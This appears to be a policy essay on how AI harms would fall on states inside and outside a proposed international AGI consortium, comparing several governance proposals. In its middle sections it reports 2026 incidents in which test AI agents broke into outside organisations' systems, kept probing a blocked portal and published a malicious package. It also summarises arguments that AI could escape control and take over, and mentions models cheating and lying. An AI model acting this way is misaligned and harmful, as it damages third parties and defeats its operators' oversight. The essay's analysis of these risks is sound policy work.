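Suppose releasing an AI model creates a risk of a pandemic with an expected harm of 100 units if no vaccine ever arrives. The harm falls equally on everyone in the world and is spread evenly over two years, and a vaccine ends the harm completely wherever people receive it. The consortium's members are its nine founders.

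| | Members get the vaccine after | Others get it after | Members' harm | Others' harm | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | – | – | 9 | 91 | 9% |
| Slow production | 12 months | 18 months | 4.5 | 68 | 6% |
| Fast production for members only | 3 months | 18 months | 1.1 | 68 | 1.6% |
| Fast production for everyone | 3 months | 6 months | 1.1 | 23 | 5% |

If members expect to gain 2 units from releasing the model, they hold it back when vaccine production is slow, because they would lose 4.5. If they can vaccinate themselves within three months, they would lose only 1.1, so they release it, and everyone else can expect to lose 68. Sharing the vaccine wouldn't change the members' decision in this example, but it would spare the others about two thirds of that loss.

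Fast vaccine production within member states is therefore the change most likely to make a pandemic's harm fall mainly on non-members, and AI might enable it by speeding up vaccine design. Large stocks of masks and medicines would have a similar effect, and so would closing borders early, as New Zealand did. Members would bear a larger share of the harm if the virus spread before anyone could make a vaccine, or changed too quickly for vaccines to keep up.

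Non-members can't rely on members' promises to share vaccine doses in an emergency, because that is when governments are most tempted to break them. Factories in non-member countries would offer better protection if they could get the vaccine's design and ingredients without a member's permission.

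## AI acting outside human control as a harm members share

Loss of control, in which operators cannot readily stop an AI system from pursuing aims they did not authorise, is the best candidate for a harm that consortium members would share with other countries. If an engineered virus spread, members might vaccinate themselves while other countries waited, but members would have no such protection from an AI system powerful enough to take control away from every government.

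Nothing on that scale has happened. But in 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computers without anyone's permission. These breaches provide a little evidence about where small failures of control do damage.

### The breaches of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Google's Gemini reportedly entered the systems of three companies in May. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security test, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI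 alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Developer and victim | Where the victim was | How the victim found out | Who bore the cost, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Hugging Face, July | US | It detected the attack itself | Hugging Face, which had to contain and investigate the attack; OpenAI, which is paying for a review |
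| OpenAI at the Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Australia | Email from OpenAI on 10 September, 12 weeks later | The Australian government, and users of the portal, which went offline |
| Anthropic at three organisations, from April | Not public | Anthropic notified them on 27 July but had trouble reaching one | The three organisations, and the owners of 15 systems that downloaded a malicious package |
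| Google at three companies, May | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Meta at one organisation | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal data and login credentials, but found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset (MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*). The companies' accounts leave some doubt about who noticed the attack first. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the Californian public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face shut the attack down days before OpenAI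 connected it to its own tests.

In the worst of three incidents during cyber tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and kept going after identifying the system as real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. A third model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine. bne IntelliNews reports in *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* that two of the three organisations had detected nothing. Anthropic says it identified all three incidents on 24 July and sent notifications three days later.

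The evidence about Google is the thinnest. It comes from bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article that describes the May incident involving Gemini as the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, so the Gemini incident was at most the first that anyone noticed.

The Medicare breach is the best documented case, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from these messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not contact Australia for another four weeks, and then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office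 learned of the breach on 19 September. The agency rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. The main harm to Australia was probably the time officials had to spend on a task force and several reviews.

Australia is a close US ally and one of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal, but OpenAI still did not warn it promptly. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry, where he apologized and said the company should have told those affected much sooner (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A small non-member that suffered the same breach would depend just as much on the company to disclose it, and would have less chance of summoning an executive to explain a delay.

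### Were the victims inside or outside the founding states?

Every victim with a clearly known location was inside the nine founding states. OpenAI's agents obtained data from at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Inc. Russia reports that California's lawsuit also mentions RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and a site called DseWiki. An American non-profit runs RubyGems, which distributes software written in the programming language Ruby. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is also an American non-profit. DseWiki's location is unclear.

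This proves very little. If the founders had only 43% of all victims, in line with their share of world output, two victims picked at random would both be in founding states about 18% of the time. Hugging Face and Medicare could therefore easily be a coincidence. Adding RubyGems and Wikimedia lowers the chance to about 3%, but these four are not a random sample. California's lawyers chose which incidents to highlight, and Australia's parliament pressed its government to publish documents. A breach in a country with no such inquiry may never become public.

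The organisations OpenAI has notified form a much larger sample than the named cases. There were over 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI has published only anonymised summaries of what its agents did. A count of the notified organisations by country would be better evidence than all the named cases together, because OpenAI found these organisations by searching its own records, which cover victims everywhere.

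Such a count would still need care, because the incidents differ greatly in seriousness. Some are what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where an agent posts material on someone else's website and the owner may have to clean it up (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). California's figure of more than 80 incidents counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

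This harm may be concentrated in rich countries, because agents that search the internet for an answer tend to end up at popular services and well-stocked public databases, and American organisations run a large share of those. An agent looking for statistics on medical spending will find more of them in Australia than in Chad.

Much of the cost also fell in the US, wherever the victims were. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which would come to over $30 million in two months. That is probably far more than any of the known victims lost. The legal penalties may be small by comparison. California is suing for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, less than the cost of a day's review. But the court could count violations differently,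 and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

American officials have reacted strongly because they think their own citizens are in danger. The Iowa Attorney General is part of a coalition of states that says OpenAI's conduct poses "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states". The coalition would have had much less reason to object if all the victims had been in Peru. In this case, pressure from a member's own officials may also protect Peruvians, because better control of OpenAI's agents protects everyone whose computers those agents might reach.

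### The case for expecting extinction

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted in response to this danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also work at MIRI, so their treaty is not independent support for the book.

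The argument for this risk starts with how developers make AI models. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, determines a model's behaviour by setting as many as trillions of numbers. Developers can't read those numbers well enough to tell why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them to give it a particular goal. Training can therefore produce a system whose goals differ from the intended ones without anyone noticing. This is tolerable while the system is weak, but one capable enough to overpower humanity might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include keeping them alive.

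Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still get models to produce output that developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it. Developers can correct these failures after seeing them, but nobody would be left to correct an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view that developers will fail to find a way to keep AI under human control in time, but argue that the risk is too high even if success is likely.

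They report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, though the figures they cite cover different outcomes. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything, so most gave less than 10%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not kill everyone. These estimates are opinions, and they vary widely between people who know the same facts.

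Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the large dangers of AI other than a takeover, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks, engineered viruses and wars. Members could also protect themselves from several of those dangers better than other states could, but wealth, distance and a strong army would not protect them from an AI takeover. At a 10% risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths in the nine founding states would be about 74 million, roughly as many as died worldwide in the Second World War. Even governments that cared only about their own citizens should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid that risk.

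The draft treaty would prohibit everyone, including the US and China, from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the amount at which members of MacAskill's consortium would need approval. The countries in charge would give up their own most valuable projects, which makes little sense unless they think AI acting outside human control would harm them too.

This shared danger also gives members a reason to care what outsiders do. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that one careless project in a country outside the treaty could cancel out everyone else's restraint. It therefore proposes offering non-members supervised computing power and giving poorer countries technical help and a discount on monitoring costs. States that pursue superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, then cyber operations, and eventually the seizure or disabling of their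 hardware.

The inducements would probably go mainly to countries that could otherwise cause trouble. MIRI's team notes that a state without many AI chips poses little threat, so a state like Malawi would have little to bargain with. Such a state would still be much safer if the treaty worked. But the enforcement measures resemble the coercion described earlier, and a coalition that feared extinction might use them on weak evidence. People living near a wrongly suspected data centre would then be harmed by measures that members took to protect themselves.

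### Deaths that members would not count

About 91% of the people killed would be living outside the nine founding states, and a consortium that cared only about its members would ignore their deaths. This alone would not make the consortium reckless. If members also received only 9% of the benefits of taking the risk, they would weigh 9% of the gains against 9% of the losses and reach the same conclusion as an impartial observer.

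The trouble is that members would probably receive most of the benefits. They would own the models, collect the profits and have any military advantage. Suppose a project would bring the world benefits that people value as much as saving the lives of 1% of humanity. An impartial observer would accept a risk of extinction of up to 1% to get them. (This ignores everyone who might be born later. Counting them would make the acceptable risk far lower.) What self-interested members would accept depends on how much of the benefit they keep:

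| Members' share of the benefits | Highest risk of extinction members would accept |
|---|---|
| 9% | 1% |
| 43% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, members would run ten times as much risk as an impartial observer would. They would go ahead at a risk just under the 10% that many experts reportedly consider realistic. Fear of their own deaths makes members careful only once the risk is very high.

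Sharing the proceeds with outsiders would therefore make members more cautious and the arrangement fairer, provided that outsiders received a fraction of the project's earnings rather than a fixed sum.

Companies have an even stronger incentive to go ahead. The MIRI team observes that a firm close to superintelligence expects enormous profits if it succeeds but would never have to pay for killing everyone. Courts can't collect damages after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make the firm's owners any more cautious than they already are for their own sake. Insurance wouldn't help for the same reason.

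That personal caution hasn't stopped the people who run the leading companies from racing. Besides Amodei's estimate, Scher and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and report that Elon Musk is racing partly because he believes the race would happen without him. This fits the earlier result that a very large shared loss doesn't restrain a player who expects a rival to cause it anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China is not among the founders of MacAskill's consortium, so the consortium could also justify continuing by saying that a rival would go ahead anyway, unless it first reached an agreement with China.

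### Failures short of takeover

A failure of control that killed nobody could still do enormous economic damage, for example by disabling payment systems or cloud computing for a week. The damage would probably fall mostly on the countries that depend most on computers. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It badly disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in the US, Britain and Australia, while China mostly escaped because few of its companies used the software.

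If an AI failure followed that pattern, members would bear more of the harm than their share of world output suggests. For example, releasing a new model might bring members a gain of 50 but cause an expected harm of 100 worldwide. If the harm were proportional to output, members would bear 43 of it and release the model. If their dependence on computers raised their share to 60, they would hold it back. The breaches of 2026 are consistent with members bearing this larger share, but they are far too few and too mild to establish it.

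Members might lose more dollars in total, but some non-members might suffer more per person. Australia needed five days to confirm the Medicare flaw, even with a round-the-clock security centre, and a ministry with two technicians might take weeks. Some poorer countries also rely on a single digital service for purposes that richer countries spread over many. Millions of Kenyans keep their money on the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and a long failure there could leave them unable to buy food.

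The conclusion also depends on the failure being digital. If a control system fault made armed drones attack the wrong people, most of the victims would live where the drones were operating, and the leading military powers seldom fight at home.

### If takeover is unlikely

Many researchers think an AI takeover is too improbable to plan around, and the breaches of 2026 give them some support. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". The company told the models to find complex ways through a computer system, switched off some of their safeguards, and failed to enforce any limits on where they went. On this view, the models did what they were told, the failure was human, and any competent organisation can learn to contain its systems better. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies encourage frightening accounts of their products because they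 need investment.

Breaches were also rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it examined, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. No model tried to seize lasting power in any of the documented cases, and Hugging Face stopped the largest attack within days.

These are good reasons not to treat the breaches as small takeovers, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger. A rate of one in 23,500 would produce over 400 breaches in ten million runs, although Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have prevented them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent kept looking for another way into the Medicare portal as the portal repeatedly blocked it. Nobody had asked it to persist, and such persistence would be more worrying in a more capable system. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's research as finding that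 models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The argument that AI could cause extinction has always been about systems much stronger than today's, so mild incidents now can neither confirm nor refute it.

If the sceptics are right, outsiders would be safer from extinction, but self-interested members would lose their main reason to hold back. In a hypothetical case, continuing with a frontier project brings members a gain of 10 but causes 100 units of exportable harm, such as lost office work and attacks on poorly defended computers. Members bear only 3 of those units. The table adds three levels of expected harm from takeover, of which members bear 9%.

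| Expected harm from takeover | Members' loss from takeover | Members' loss from other harms | Members' total loss | Do members continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 | 3 | 21 | No |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

In the first row, members stop because they fear for themselves, which also spares outsiders 97 units of other harm. Relatedly, Scher and colleagues argue that people who don't worry about takeover might still support a halt because it would also reduce unemployment and misuse. In the bottom row, members continue and outsiders bear the 97 units. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely should therefore pay more attention to how a consortium treats non-members, because its members could leave most of the remaining harms to others.

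Halting a project protects outsiders from every harm it would have caused, but members might find narrower ways to protect themselves. If they learned to control AI reliably, they could continue the project without the danger of takeover, and the harms that fall mainly on outsiders would remain. Reliable control would also make coercion easier, because a government can only threaten its neighbours with AI systems that obey it.

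## What one consortium proposal offers the states outside it

A consortium that could control its AI might still protect outsiders if it had promised to. MacAskill's design includes such promises for non-members that earn "good standing". The draft treaty that Forethought published with the design sets two conditions for this status. A state must verifiably refrain from training any model above 10^27 operations without permission, and it must not launch cyberattacks or take "other aggressive action" against members.

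A state that meets both conditions can buy access to the consortium's models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. MacAskill calls this access cheap but restricted. The state can also trade in AI products and AI-made goods, and members pledge not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing share 10% of the consortium's equity, with half divided equally and half by population. The draft treaty adds "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which may mean resources in space, but doesn't define a fair share.

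A state that refuses gets none of this, and members exclude it from all AI-related trade. Once AGI existed, almost all traded goods would have some connection to AI, so this sanction could come close to a full embargo.

His main reason for offering the benefits is security. He wants outsiders to gain enough from the arrangement that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy, race or cut corners on safety. He mentions fairness and better lives only in a parenthesis. But the terms are more generous than security alone would require. Malawi, which could hardly train a rival model, would get the same terms as Russia. The Philippines would give up very little, because it has no prospect of training a model above the threshold.

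### What the equity is worth to the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry earns about $40 billion a year, so losing a tenth of it would cost $4 billion. Could the equity replace that? Apart from the nine founders, the United Nations has 184 member states, with about 7.4 billion people between them, including 115 million Filipinos. If all 184 are in good standing, the Philippines' part of the equity is

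5% ÷ 184 + 5% × 115 ÷ 7,400 ≈ 0.027% + 0.078% ≈ 0.105%.

To pay the Philippines $4 billion a year, the consortium would have to distribute about $3.8 trillion in annual profit, or roughly 3% of current world output. The $3.8 trillion figure is calculated from the percentages in the proposal and is not MacAskill's estimate.

| Profit distributed per year | Philippines' part | Per Filipino | Fraction of a $4 billion loss |
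|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.90 | 3% |
| $1 trillion | $1.05 billion | $9 | 26% |
| $3.8 trillion | $4 billion | $35 | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $10.5 billion | $91 | 262% |

The calculation assumes that the consortium pays out profit in proportion to equity, that nobody taxes the payment, and that only non-founders share the 10%. The proposal reserves that 10% for "all countries that are in good standing", which could include the founders. If they were included, the required profit would be a little over $4 trillion. If the laid-off workers found jobs that produced half as much, the loss would be $2 billion and the required profit would halve. AI that could do all of the industry's work would put the full $40 billion at risk, and replacing that would take $38 trillion a year in profit.

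The payments also don't depend on how much harm a country suffers. With $1 trillion in distributed profit, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would receive roughly $27,000 per person, because half the reserved equity is split equally among countries. The Philippines would receive $9 per person. Dividing all the reserved equity by population would raise the Philippines' share to about 0.155%, but a country with no outsourcing industry would still get as much per person as one that had lost 200,000 jobs.

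Timing is another problem. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and he wants the project's runs to be perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. A project spending this much may have no profit to distribute for years, while an American company can drop its Manila call centre as soon as the contract ends.

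The equity would make members only slightly more careful. In the earlier extinction example, the highest risk that self-interested members would accept was proportional to the benefits they kept. If they give away a tenth of the benefits, that limit falls by a tenth, for instance from 10% to 9%.

### Access, chips and the pledge on sovereignty

The promise of access is a response to June 2026, when foreign users could not use two models for 18 days. The proposal is a real improvement because the US could not strip a country of its good standing with a letter from the Commerce Department. That would be a major decision, which the other founders could block.

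A country can keep its good standing and still lose useful access. The draft treaty covers only models that the consortium has chosen to make available, and it omits the word "cheap". It guarantees neither notice before a model is withdrawn nor a minimum quality. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but not what to charge for it or how to restrict its use. The US could presumably settle those questions with its 52% of the votes.

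The draft also weakens a non-member's best fallback, which is to run a large open-weight model on its own hardware. It lists the ability to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, as a benefit members get beyond what non-members in good standing receive. A non-member would therefore have trouble building that hardware. It would also have promised not to train a frontier model, so it would depend more on the consortium than the Philippines now depends on American companies.

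The sovereignty pledge is stronger than it first appears. It covers AI "or resulting capabilities", so members couldn't evade it by having an AI system design a weapon and then using the weapon without AI. It also forbids any violation of sovereignty, whereas the restraint Patell and Guest discuss protects only a state's survival. Capturing a foreign president, for example, would presumably break the pledge even if the state survived.

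Threatening to raise a country's API prices unless it hands over an oilfield might not break the pledge to respect sovereignty, because states don't usually treat economic pressure as a violation of sovereignty. The pledge also covers a state only while it is in good standing, and members decide when a state has taken "aggressive action". A government that seized an American company's data centre during a dispute could lose the pledge's protection when it most needed it.

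### Harms that none of the terms cover

MacAskill's proposal offers non-members no benefit that deals with cyberattacks by criminals, such as advance warning of software flaws, help fixing them, or early access to defensive models. Restricted access could easily exclude the models best at finding vulnerabilities, since those are also the most dangerous to share. A ministry in Manila would still get members' fixes to widely used software, but it would get no help fixing its own systems.

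The terms also don't mention vaccines, protective equipment or the right to manufacture them. Trade in AI-made goods would let the Philippines buy a vaccine that AI had designed, but it could still have to wait behind rich countries, as poorer countries did for COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021.

The draft treaty tries to prevent such disasters. It defines a "safe" model as one that cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as developing novel bioweapons, and that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control. These safeguards would protect everyone if they worked, but the treaty gives states outside the consortium no claim if they fail. If one of the consortium's agents broke into a Kenyan payment service, members would have no stated duty to tell Kenya or pay for the damage.

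### Who could enforce the promises

The answer differs from one promise to the next, because the US can settle some questions alone but needs partners for others.

| Promise | Who could weaken or break it | What a non-member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Equity payments | Presumably the US, by voting to distribute less profit | Very little |
| Access on good terms | Presumably the US, by changing prices or restrictions | Use older models or chips it already owns |
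| Good standing | The US together with at least five other founders and enough votes | Persuade the US, or any four founders, to object |
| The pledge on sovereignty | Whichever member commands the AI systems | Appeal to the other founders |

The third row assumes that a state has good standing until members vote to remove it. If members had to vote to grant it, the US alone could keep a country out. The draft treaty also leaves out the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. Without it, the US could pass a major decision with the votes of countries that had bought equity later, even if most founders objected.

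Members could also reduce the equity payments without breaking any rule. If they had the consortium charge their own companies $100 billion less a year, it would have $100 billion less profit to distribute. The countries in good standing would lose $10 billion, and members and other investors would lose $90 billion. Since the members' companies would save $100 billion, members would come out about $10 billion ahead.

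A ban on price discrimination would prevent this, and the real Intelsat had one. When competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, it also had to lower them in poor countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Such a ban is easier to check than a promise of "cheap" access, because outsiders can compare their prices with what members pay. But Intelsat's ban also contributed to rich countries withdrawing their support, which led to its privatisation in 2001. The US had backed Intelsat partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and had less reason to keep paying for their goodwill after the Soviet Union collapsed.

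MacAskill's proposal includes physical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and if the technology allowed it, decrypting the model weights would require two thirds of the founders. These safeguards protect the other founders against the US. Non-members would have no kill switch or piece of the weights, and all of the computing power would be in founding states. Outsiders would therefore have nothing to withhold, whereas holding chips in escrow abroad would give them that option.

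The position of states outside the consortium could also get worse over time. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Intelsat's first agreement was also temporary, and its replacement cut the US from a guaranteed majority to a cap of 40% of the votes. But everyone had expected the American technological lead to shrink, whereas a consortium with AGI might be far stronger when it renegotiated. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) accepts that a project with a large enough lead might hand power back to others, but says this would be the project's own choice. The Intelsat paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce even the members' commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

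Outsiders would therefore do better to ask for things they can keep. Chips installed in Manila, or a working vaccine factory there, would still be useful if the consortium later broke its promises.

### Sharing among members, or selling shares

MAGIC, the older and stricter plan, would let every state join and share the benefits. For states that refused to sign, Hausenloy and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips, their designs and chipmaking equipment. They expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as cures for diseases. Sharing such a result with one more country costs almost nothing, so members would have little reason to withhold it. Profits from general-purpose AI would come later, and Hausenloy and colleagues promise to distribute them fairly but give no formula.

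The Philippines could join MAGIC and have some say in its decisions, which good standing wouldn't provide. Its influence might be small, since Hausenloy and colleagues expect security to require many states to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. A precise 0.1% may also be worth more than an undefined fair share, because a government can tell when it hasn't received 0.1%.

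*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) bases governance on companies instead of a treaty. One or more corporations would develop AGI under the regulation of a host government, probably the US, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. Bostrom thinks today's AI industry already roughly fits this model.

The main difference for a poor country is that it would have to pay for its stake. If the corporation were worth $10 trillion, the 0.105% stake that the Philippines would get free under MacAskill's plan would cost $10.5 billion, about 2% of the country's annual output. But the Philippines could choose a larger stake, and the shares would act as insurance, because they would probably rise in value if AI became good enough to replace its call centres. Full insurance would be expensive. If a share cost 25 times its annual profit, a stake earning $4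 billion a year would cost $100 billion, a fifth of the country's annual output. Bostrom acknowledges that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, and suggests that charities or sovereign wealth funds could buy shares for them.

He compares the distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else scores 0.96, and global share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The same method gives roughly 0.85 to 0.88 for MacAskill's equity, depending on who buys the 23% that is for sale. This assumes that governments share the money equally among their citizens, which makes any government project look more equal. The consortium would therefore distribute money slightly more equally than global share ownership does, but control less equally, because non-members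 in good standing apparently get no votes. With only the founders voting, the figure for control is about 0.94.

Shareholders' rights may also be easier to enforce than a treaty promise. A Philippine pension fund would hold the same shares as American investors, who would resist any attempt to confiscate them, and courts have long experience of protecting shareholders. But the US could still force foreigners to sell, though Bostrom wants it to promise not to. It would also tax the profits first, which gives the host country an advantage that Bostrom thinks an Intelsat-style treaty might prevent.

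Share ownership does little about the other harms. Bostrom thinks the host government might restrict AI sales to other countries, whoever owned the company, and the basic model includes no pledge on sovereignty. He does suggest spreading data centres across several countries and giving a group of foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the data centres in the US would stop unless enough of those governments regularly approved. A consortium could give some of those keys to non-members, though a government that withheld its approval might also cut its own hospitals off from the AI.

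### Compared with having no consortium

MacAskill's strongest defence is that outsiders might get less from a project run by the US alone. Such a project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence, by Bostrom's count. The US could also withdraw access or threaten another state without anyone else's agreement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that if several governments wrote an AI's rules, each would want it to refuse to help with coups, including a coup in the US. This would protect outsiders too, since an American dictator with superintelligence would be at least as dangerous to them as to Americans.

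It wouldn't protect them from democracies, though. Democratically elected governments issued the June order, captured Maduro and bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion adds only about one or two more. That may be a reasonable measure of the variety of moral views in charge, but it is a poor measure of who gets hurt, because over 90% of the people who could suffer an exported harm live outside the founding states.

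A consortium might also be more generous than its members would be separately. In the same interview, MacAskill described "moral public goods", such as poverty relief, which people care about a little and will pay for if everyone else does. If the founders split the cost of a grant to outsiders in proportion to their equity, the US would pay 78% of it and a typical junior founder about 3%. The junior founder would vote for the grant if it valued a dollar given to outsiders at more than 3 cents, but the US would do so only if it valued that dollar at more than 78 cents. Junior founders such as New Zealand and the Netherlands would therefore be the outsiders' most likely allies, but they have few votes.

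The comparison with competing private companies is much less favourable, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was "more agnostic and confused" about it. Competing companies have to keep prices low, and they give countries a choice of supplier. A consortium with a monopoly could charge more, and the returns it paid on the equity would come from its profits on customers everywhere.

If countries buy AI in proportion to their output, the Philippines, with about 0.4% of world output, would contribute roughly four dollars of the profit for every dollar it got back. Countries outside the nine founders would together contribute 57% of the profit and receive 10%, plus whatever they earned on shares they bought. Malawi would gain, because it has about 0.01% of world output but would receive about 0.04% of the profit. The equity would therefore be a net transfer to the poorest countries but only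 a partial refund to middle-income ones like the Philippines.

The gain in safety could outweigh all of this. Forethought expects a consortium with no close rival to have more time to fix problems and more freedom to pause. If this reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 115,000 Filipino lives in expectation, which most people would consider worth far more than $4 billion a year. But MacAskill warns that a consortium could be more bureaucratic than a US-only project, and that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover.
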